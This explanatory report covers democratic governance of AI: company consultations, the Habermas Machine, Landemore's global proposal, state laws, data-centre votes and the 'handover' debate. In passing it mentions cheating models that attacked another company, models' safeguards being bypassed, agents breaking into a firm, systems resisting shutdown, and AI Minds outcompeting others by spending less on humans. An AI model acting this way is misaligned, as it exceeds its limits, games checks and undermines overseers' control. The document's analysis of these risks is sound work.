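Tang admits that Community Notes is "far from perfect" but thinks it improved on moderators who made global rules in private. That seems fair, since X publishes the code and data, which outsiders used to discover most of these faults. The method is much better at finding what people can accept than at resolving their disagreements.

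### What AI companies asked the public

AI companies have run larger consultations than Taiwan's, and Landemore, who advised OpenAI on one of them, describes most of the main ones.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What changed | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum on virtual reality (2022) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed bullying and harassment in small online groups | Participants' opinions | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with Meta |
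| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a test model on the rules | Anthropic and its partners |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built and tried out ways to consult the public | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work | The teams and OpenAI |
| Meta's Community Forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Discussed chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivities and how long to keep data | Participants' opinions | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with Meta |
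| OpenAI's collective alignment survey (2025) | More than 1,000 people around the world | Ranked chatbot answers to difficult questions | OpenAI revised some of its written rules for models | OpenAI |

Collective Constitutional AI is the most interesting of these, because the public's answers were used to train a model that researchers could test. Anthropic normally trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles that the model uses to judge and improve its own answers. For this experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked a sample of Americans to write the principles. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. Polis also sorts participants into groups by how they vote.

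The researchers then chose statements by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, a simple form of bridging. If 95% of one group and 45% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43. A statement that 68% of each group supports scores about 0.46 and ranks higher, even though its average support is slightly lower (68% against 70%). This method excluded statements that split the groups, including one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another to roughly the opposite effect.

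About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people rated them as about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, such as age and disability. The two models' political leanings were similar.

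Landemore concludes that public input "can make a model better". The experiment supports that, at least for this pair of models and this measure of bias. It is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that a company can let the public write the rules without making its product worse. The public's control was incomplete. Each person voted on about 35 of more than a thousand statements, and researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Participants supplied material for the finished list but never approved it as a whole.

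Anthropic hasn't repeated the exercise for its main models. According to Landemore, a small team at the company wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. The company did interview nearly 81,000 of its users in one week, using an AI interviewer that worked in 70 languages. But it asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, and a company can learn a lot from such answers without giving up any control.

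OpenAI's programme paid ten teams $100,000 each. One team, which built on the Taiwanese consultation network vTaiwan, used Polis to let participants set the agenda before they discussed any policy. The Philippine news organisation Rappler used a chatbot to interview focus groups, suggest policies and put them to a vote. Landemore complains that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. The 2025 survey dealt more directly with the company's products. OpenAI found that participants mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Their answers also pointed towards some changes, and OpenAI chose which of these to adopt. None of the results in the table were binding on the company that asked for them.

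The companies also asked the public about only a narrow part of their work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of AI development at which the public could have a say. The first is deciding whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, and later ones include choosing which data to collect and what to train the system to achieve. The exercises in the table mostly came after those decisions. For example, people could say how a chatbot should talk about religion, but not whether the company should train a more powerful one, which is the most important decision on the safety-first view.

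### A machine that drafts compromises

Polis and Community Notes can only choose between statements that people have written. A language model can write new ones. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published experiments in *Science* with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after a German philosopher who thought that people reach understanding by exchanging reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

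1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of statements (32, for instance) that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the best drafts.
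5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a new set.
6. The members rank the new drafts, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. In one experiment, each group compared the machine's statement with one by a human mediator, and people preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also found its statements clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards. The team got similar results from an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election was the main reason people liked the statements.

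The human mediators were ordinary participants chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine finished in seconds, while the humans needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues think that its speed and fairness are more useful than any superhuman skill, because it could in principle serve groups too large for any human mediator. However, the experiments used groups of about five, and agreement in such small groups may not tell us much about agreement among millions of citizens.

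How the simulated election counts votes is also a political choice. Suppose the system predicts that three members would score draft A 9 out of 10 and the fourth would score it 1, while all four would score draft B 6. Draft A has the higher total (28 against 24), and three of the four members prefer it. But if the aim is to do as well as possible for the least satisfied member, draft B should win. Researchers tried both approaches in an earlier version of the machine. The 2024 version counted rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate their scores. Draft A wins under that rule, although a bridging system would probably have chosen B.

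The first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but the revised ones overrepresented minorities. A group that loses every vote might welcome this side effect, but no participant had asked for it.

The fall in disagreement also has more than one possible explanation. People may have understood each other better, or a fluent summary may have persuaded some of them. AI can be very persuasive even when it openly argues for one side, and a mediator has the advantage that people expect it to be neutral. The machine's builders ran all these tests, including the replication, so an independent trial would be valuable.

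### Can losers accept a decision that a model helped to make?

Lazar and Manuali reviewed these projects in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) and were mostly unconvinced. They object to using language models in formal decisions, where some people have to lose, but not to using them to help people look things up or translate.

Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models summarizing text report common points well but often miss rare, important ones. Suppose a government receives 10,000 comments on a plan to close a hospital. Most repeat the same two arguments, but twelve are from dialysis patients who explain that no bus would get them to the next hospital in time. A summary without their comments might look accurate to almost everyone else. Human officials miss things too, but different officials miss different things, and someone can hold them responsible. If every ministry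 uses the same model, the summaries may all omit the same kinds of comments.

Models have become much better at handling long documents since their review in mid-2024, so mistakes of this kind are probably less common now. The objection about opacity doesn't depend on how good the model is. In a majority vote, the losers can see how many votes each side got and check the count. If a language model turns thousands of comments into one "consensus" statement, they can't reconstruct how it did so, and running it again may give a different answer. Lazar and Manuali ask what reason the losers then have to accept the result. The losers might also suspect that somebody had tampered with the model, which people would certainly try to do in an important dispute.

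This objection is strong against a model that makes the decision and weaker against one that only drafts options. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups ranked the statements themselves, and their votes can be counted as easily as any others. But whoever writes the ballot has power over the result. If the machine drafts 32 statements and shows people only four, they can't vote for the other 28. One remedy would be to publish all the drafts and let any participant put a rejected one back on the ballot. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Community Notes, because anyone can run its formula on the same ratings.

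Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a shortage of good compromises holds politics back. Participants in these experiments usually discussed questions that didn't affect them much, and they were under no pressure. One of OpenAI's ten teams had GPT-4 write statements on abortion policy, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". They might have read them much more suspiciously if the statements had been about to become law. In a real dispute over a hospital, most of the possible compromises may already be well known, and each side may be holding out for something better.

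This seems right about conflicts between organised interests, but it is less convincing about the many AI questions on which most people haven't yet taken sides. For example, few voters have a fixed view on how long a chatbot should keep their conversations. A tool that helps them find a reasonable rule might be more useful now than in ten years, when parties and companies will have chosen their positions.

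### A consultation of a billion people

Landemore wants to use these tools for the whole world. Her proposal of August 2026 has three stages, which she calls tiers:

| Stage | What happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation | AI companies' chatbots ask their users what AI should do, what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it | A short interim statement, within months |
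| 2. Online deliberation | People around the world discuss the statement with each other in real time, with AI facilitators | A fuller text that people have tested and corrected |
| 3. Assemblies | Local and national citizens' assemblies meet, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly concludes | A version that confirms, changes or replaces the earlier ones |

The order allows for uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive. If it is close, the world will at least have the interim statement, and otherwise the slower stages can follow. Landemore starts with chatbots because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month. She credits the idea of a global AI constitution to Bakker, who also helped build the Habermas Machine.

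She acknowledges that the statement from the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users are a "possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity". She still defends it, arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discarding the constitutions.

Having a huge number of participants doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that a quarter of the world's people use these chatbots, and 60% of them want AI companies to move faster, compared with 40% of everyone else. The worldwide figure is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40%, or 45%. A survey of every user, about two billion people, would report 60% and wrongly suggest that a majority of the world wants faster progress. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would usually come within three points of the true figure. The historical comparison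 also has a weakness, because excluded people often had to fight for a very long time to correct those constitutions, and Landemore wants to hurry because there may be little time.

Her other main caveat is that if models summarised humanity's answers with no check, the "global" statement might express the values of one narrow culture. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average person surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. The models also made the world's moral outlooks look more alike than they are.

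Landemore suggests reporting results by region, so that disagreements such as one between Europe and Africa over data stay visible. She would also have several companies' models debate the draft, with a record of which positions they took and abandoned. Regional reports would help, but the debate might help less than she hopes, because it won't expose a bias the models share, and the investigation suggests that many of them do share one. Showing people in each region the summary of their own answers and asking whether it reflects their views would be a more reliable check.

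The second stage already has a small precedent. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels points to Engaged California, a state platform where residents discuss AI's effects on work and society with the help of AI. Tino Cuéllar, who helped design it, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Landemore compares the force of the final document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the document, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. She adds that many governments that signed the Declaration violate it daily. The comparison also doesn't fit her timetable well, because the Declaration took decades to gain its influence.

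The first stage depends on the companies that the statement would be about, because they would ask the questions, supply the models and hold the answers. Landemore wants governments to pay for the third stage and the United Nations to convene the global assembly, so that companies don't end up owning a process they started. But the first stage is the cheapest for governments and the easiest for companies to advertise. If nobody pays for the other two stages, the interim draft could become permanent.

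## Who has binding power over AI developers?

Even if Landemore's consultation ran through all three stages, no company would have to obey the result. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argued in 2025 that this is typical of projects that promise democratic AI. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which introduces their paper, Farrell complains that companies consult people on questions they would rather not answer themselves, such as when a chatbot should criticise a public figure. The consultations leave out the decisions that affect profits, including who decides on a new model's release and who gets the money.

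Farrell explains the problem with a distinction from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A representative can *resemble* the people she represents, or she can *act for* them. An assembly that resembles the public, like a scale map, gives fairly accurate information about something larger. To act for people, a representative must be authorised by them to make commitments on their behalf, and she must answer to them afterwards.

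Suppose a company recruits a panel of 100 people with the same proportions of nurses, farmers and conservatives as the population. The panel recommends delaying a new model by six months, and the company releases it the next day. Although the panel was representative, it couldn't bind the company. A member of parliament may resemble hardly any of her constituents, but she can vote for a law that delays the model, and they can vote her out if they dislike the delay. The public can't vote out the panel, which has already disbanded.

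Farrell suspects that panels appeal to engineers because choosing a small sample that keeps a population's main features is a lot like compressing a file. Panels also let companies claim public backing on awkward questions without giving up any control. (He thinks many of the people who work on them are sincere.)

Farrell and Han would rather start from lasting groups with their own interests, such as parties and social movements. One of their examples is the American rule for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families. It took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept, which is a very long time in AI. Organised groups also miss people who never join anything, whom selection by lottery can reach. But they are right that a company can know exactly what the public wants and still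 ignore it.

### How much power has a company given away?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to measure this. They first posted their framework in 2024, so they weren't answering Farrell and Han, but it meets part of the complaint by separating consultations from processes with real power. They borrowed the idea from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which records how much of the driving has passed from the person to the machine. Here power passes from a company or government to a democratic process:

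| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on how far an AI may persuade people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A public panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Writes the decision | The panel's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed beforehand |
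| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the panel's rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A new panel meets whenever the company is about to deploy a model |
| 5 | Controls the system itself | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to revise the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 consultation, arguably reached level 1. Anthropic used one clause from it to train a model it deployed. The consultation could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand on fixed criteria for editing and rejecting the public's rules, or level 3 if it had promised to adopt them.

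Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at level 4, because they bind Meta and cases reach the board regularly, but they put its advice on Meta's wider policies at only level 1. The board was not designed to be representative of the public, and it does not closely resemble Meta's users. Meta's Community Forums were designed to resemble the public, but they have almost no power.

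The levels measure only how much power has moved, and giving power to a badly run process can do harm. For instance, a panel that heard only from the company's engineers could bind everyone to a poor decision. The framework leaves open which decisions the public should make, but Ovadya and colleagues think the case for public control is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't easily opt out and when the effects are large. Their example is setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, which is similar to the decisions Farrell says companies avoid. A company could reach level 4 on its chatbot's tone and stay at level 0 on releases, so its level means little unless the decisions it covers are specified.

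The harder problem is enforcing the promise. Suppose a company gives a panel binding power over releases for two years, and in the fifth month a rival launches a better model. If the company made the promise only in a blog post, its board can drop it. Ovadya and colleagues ask whether a company can bind itself legally and technically, and they don't think companies can replace governments. They argue that governments can't do the job alone either, because companies know more, can act faster and operate across borders. That is a fair argument for trying these processes inside companies, but usually only a court can force a company to keep a promise it wants to break.

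### Who decides inside Anthropic?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). Buyers got almost no control. Fortune reported in October that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

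The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

This structure could help with safety, because angry investors couldn't replace the directors if the board delayed a model at a cost of billions of dollars. But the public couldn't replace them either if the board approved a release that most people thought reckless. In Pitkin's terms, the trustees are roughly the reverse of a citizens' panel. They have real power and may well act in the public's interest, but the public didn't authorise them and can't hold them to account. The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended, so they are a weaker guarantee than a law that the company can't change.

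Staff also decide what values the company's models should have. A small team wrote the constitution for Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which the company published in January 2026. The following month, Amodei suggested in a podcast interview that representative governments might contribute to the constitution, but he said he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are so slow. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes this and a September television interview in which a reporter asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then said he was thinking of oversight or joint governance and wasn't sure about handing it over. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

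That worry is reasonable, but Amodei expects joint governance to take years, and he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both forecasts are right, seven founders and a trust will still be in charge when it arrives. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use.

### Orders, threats and promises

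The US government can stop an AI company quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut off access to both. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

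Three months later the administration was pushing in the opposite direction. Trump warned that any AI company trying to hold back progress would face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power", according to Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026). He then had AI company leaders sign the voluntary accord on superintelligence, which Austin calls only "morally binding". The next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, revealed that he was investigating several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relationship with the companies.

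The president already has a lot of binding power over AI developers, but he uses it case by case. A company can't look up which kinds of safety cooperation he will permit and which he will treat as illegal collusion. Austin objects that no legislature, open process or public vote produced the arrangement. Americans did elect Trump, whereas nobody elected Altman, who recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. But voters can judge a president only once every four years, on everything he has done, and they need to know about his decisions to judge them.

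OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees that body and can step in when it fails, whereas no agency would oversee the AI companies' version.

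### What do the laws require, and can anyone test it?

State laws set out duties in advance. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

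Congress has passed nothing comparable. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) highlights three proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

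| Law or proposal | What it would compel | Do the necessary tests exist? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Yes for the documents. For incidents, only if somebody notices them |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
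| SB 315, Illinois (audits from 2028) | Annual independent audits | Yes, where a company's promises are specific enough to check |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed by Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Partly. Tests can find a danger but can't rule one out |
| MONITOR Act (proposed by Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not if approval means proof of safety |
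| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mostly for inspection and liability, only roughly for the growth of capabilities |

The state laws require little that engineers can't already do. An official can check whether a company has published a framework without knowing how to align anything. Reporting is harder, because a company can report only what its monitoring catches. OpenAI's cheating models came to wide attention only after they attacked another company. Audits depend on how specific a company's promises are. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to test every model for a named list of dangerous abilities, but can't do much with a promise to keep risks "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording in the companies' policies.

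The penalties may also be too small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. Taiwan's fines worked on Meta because they applied to every advertisement and added up to more than its local profit.

Schiff's approval rule is the clearest example of why a law's wording matters when the tests are imperfect. Suppose ten out of a hundred new models are dangerous and evaluators can detect seven of them. If the regulator must approve any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, three dangerous models will reach the public. If companies must prove that their models are safe, the regulator will stop those three but may also have to refuse many of the ninety harmless ones, since passing today's tests doesn't prove that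 a model is safe. Lawmakers can adopt either rule before the tests improve, but they have to choose whether they would rather approve some dangerous models or refuse some harmless ones.

The SAFE AI Act relies less on testing each model. If a company's agents broke into another firm, a court would have to establish what happened and how much damage it caused, which courts do routinely. An evaluator inside the company could also watch how staff respond to a warning. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be much harder to enforce, because regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't game. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if it passed in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028, after the six to twelve months that Amodei was worried about in September.

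None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. A new Congress convenes in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Companies are also trying to influence future legislation. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November, but Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

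A developer that asks for federal rules may sincerely want to be bound, but it may also prefer one federal regulator to fifty state ones. One reason for suspicion is a draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

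### What voters decided in November

Most Americans say they want binding rules. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Newsweek reports Quinnipiac findings that 91% support safety guardrails and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

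These are large majorities, but the questions were easy to agree with. Hardly anyone opposes guardrails, and the polls don't show what people would accept as one. The *Journal*'s question about a pause also combined two things, so someone who only wanted to stop a data centre near her home might have said yes.

Voters have used actual power over AI through ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from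 earlier in the year, 57% of respondents opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried about electricity costs, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

A binding measure of this kind would count as at least level 3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, higher than any of the AI companies' consultations. It can block a building on a particular site, or set conditions on its noise and water use. It can't control what the computers would have been used for, because a town that turns away a data centre doesn't know whether the centre would have trained a dangerous model or stored hospital scans. It also can't control whether a company releases a model it has already trained.

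Refusals also move construction to other towns. A company that needs five sites and has sixty towns to choose from can be refused by forty-one and still have nineteen left. If nearly every town refused, the combined effect would be a national limit on computing power, and AI development would probably slow down. But nobody would have debated or chosen that limit, and it would push companies to build abroad, where American inspectors have less access.

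A company that brought its own power station and used very little water might win the next vote, and it could then train the same model. So the votes are good evidence that people dislike paying for data centres, but much weaker evidence of what they think about superintelligence. The results do show that voters will use binding power over AI companies when it is on the ballot.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

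Every arrangement so far leaves some group of people in charge. In late November, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should stay in charge once AI is much better at making decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decisions to superintelligent systems. The argument is that if self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than any official, it may be irrational or even wrong to keep the official in charge.

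Mills relied on anonymous sources, a company slide, several years old, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's own remarks. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but distinguished this from letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also thought that no single actor should decide where automation stops, according to 凤凰网's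 *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026).

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Most of the remarks Mills collected, however, fit Amodei's distinction because they are about tasks. The clearest exception is from a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this as only one possibility and said that people's values might guide the distribution.

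The denial and the report could both be true, because Amodei was describing his own beliefs and Mills was mostly describing his staff's. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by the story.

The distinction is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a city lets an AI system allocate public housing to the neediest of 10,000 applicants. Each allocation is a task. But the council hasn't said whether a family of six in two rooms is needier than a man who can't climb his own stairs, so the system has to make thousands of such judgments, which together are the city's housing policy.

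A more useful question may be whether people can take the decision back. If the council can read the system's reasons, overrule it and switch it off, the council has delegated the work but is still answerable for it. Without those powers, the system has power without accountability and, in Pitkin's sense, no longer acts for anyone. Democratic control does need technical safety here, because the council can switch off only a system that doesn't resist shutdown. Democratic control also needs people who still understand the work well enough to take it over again.

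Amodei's rivals say much the same as he does. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and that Altman called people losing control "a terrible sales pitch", even in return for a cure for cancer. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses such executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. His criticism is fair, but his own statement didn't commit Anthropic to anything specific either.

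Some people expect a handover of power to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says that people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that machines will come to run society. He says they agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told Teslo that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That estimate is weak evidence without a proper survey, but even a much smaller share would be far out of line with public opinion if these people were making the decisions.

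Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes a handover but doubts that opposing it is enough: "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." He expects strong pressure for a handover once anybody builds a superintelligence, and thinks every known alternative would then look even worse in some way. If he is right, people would have to use their power before then, by deciding whether to build it. Lovely wants people to make that decision too, but on democratic grounds, arguing that a legitimate process would begin with it and that no public would have agreed to build a technology meant to replace its labour.

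Lovely's prediction about the public goes further than the polls, which show support for a pause and for rules but not for giving up on AI. His complaint about permission is stronger. Most entrepreneurs don't need a vote before they build something, but AI developers have told the public that their product might cause human extinction.

Amodei wrote in November that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say how much autonomy would be too much. Anthropic reported in its share sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up development of the next. Somebody at Anthropic will have to decide where to limit Claude's autonomy in this work, and no American law yet sets a limit.

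## Could many communities with their own AI withstand more powerful systems?

Decisions like that one matter so much because a few companies own the strongest AI. Audrey Tang would rather spread AI among many communities. Tang describes Plurality as "a lateral diffusion of technical capabilities", in which each community steers the AI it uses.

The basic unit is what Tang calls a *kami*, after the spirits in Japan's Shinto tradition that look after a single river or tree. Tang writes that a river's guardian "has no ambition to manage the forest" on Civic AI, the website of a project run with Caroline Green at the University of Oxford. An AI system wouldn't be limited in this way by default, so engineers would have to build in limits, including caps on its resources, a shutdown date, a pact not to expand, and a requirement for fresh democratic approval before it takes on anything new.

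Suppose a river town wants an AI system to warn residents about floods. The project's "6-Pack of Care" suggests six things to ask about it:

| Pack | What to ask | What the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What do the people closest to the problem notice that institutions miss? | The underpass floods an hour before the river gauge shows anything |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the system, and what happens if they fail? | A named council officer, with money set aside for anyone the system harms |
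| Competence | Does it work in practice? | Auditors run it alongside the old sirens for a winter before anyone relies on it |
| Responsiveness | Can people contest what it does and force a repair? | A caravan park that got no warning can demand a correction |
| Solidarity | Do the rules around it reward cooperation more than lock-in? | The town can move its records to another supplier |
| Symbiosis | Does it stay local, limited and temporary? | It closes after five years unless residents renew it |

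The list adapts care ethics, which starts from people's needs and relationships, and draws particularly on political theorist Joan Tronto's phases of care. Tang thinks other kinds of ethics will struggle once AI works thousands of times faster than people. Judging an action by its outcome requires somebody to predict the outcome, and following a rule requires somebody to interpret it in good faith. According to the University of Oxford's *Civic AI* page, the approach is meant to supplement existing alignment work.

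A good carer is pleased when her patient no longer needs her, and the project wants a kami to see its own shutdown as success in the same way. That would be an excellent attitude in an AI system, but getting a very capable system to have it is an unsolved problem in technical alignment.

Plurality also relies on *subsidiarity*, the principle that people should solve each problem at the most local level that can handle it. The town would look after its own drains. If opening its floodgates would flood the next town, the two towns' systems would follow a shared agreement, and a body for the whole river would step in only if the agreement failed. The project's answers to critics on Civic AI leave open who decides what counts as local and who may move a problem up a level.

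Finally, Tang wants technology that makes defence easier than attack. Supporters call this *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation and democracy. On the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira and Tang (2026) discussed one example, Taiwan's software for catching scam advertisements. It handles familiar scams automatically, so people mostly need to report new kinds.

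A town could benefit from all this even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, but it is much less clear that the town's system could survive alongside one.

### The system that spends less on people

In October 2025, Tang discussed this problem with an AI safety researcher who goes by plex. They published the transcript as *Conversation with plex* (2025).

Tang conceded that, by default, an agent that maximises something beats one that settles for "good enough". Tang hoped that a closer form of cooperation would be more stable, in which people might live inside larger AI systems much as mitochondria live inside cells as part of them. But plex expected the people to become "an unnecessary appendage", because systems that stopped consulting them would beat those that didn't.

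Tang then brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AI Minds run spaceships and are fond of their human passengers. plex considers the Culture a reasonably successful utopia, but thinks it works because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. If each Mind pursued only its own interests, those that devoted fewer resources to passengers would gradually outcompete the others. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would meet it with whatever version of 100,000 humans used the fewest resources.

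A small difference in spending can eventually make one AI system much larger than another. Suppose two systems start at the same size. One grows by 10% a period, while the other spends some of its income on human welfare and so grows by 9%. After ten periods the faster system is about 10% larger. After 100 periods it is (1.10 / 1.09)^100, or about 2.5, times as large, and after 500 it is about 96 times as large.

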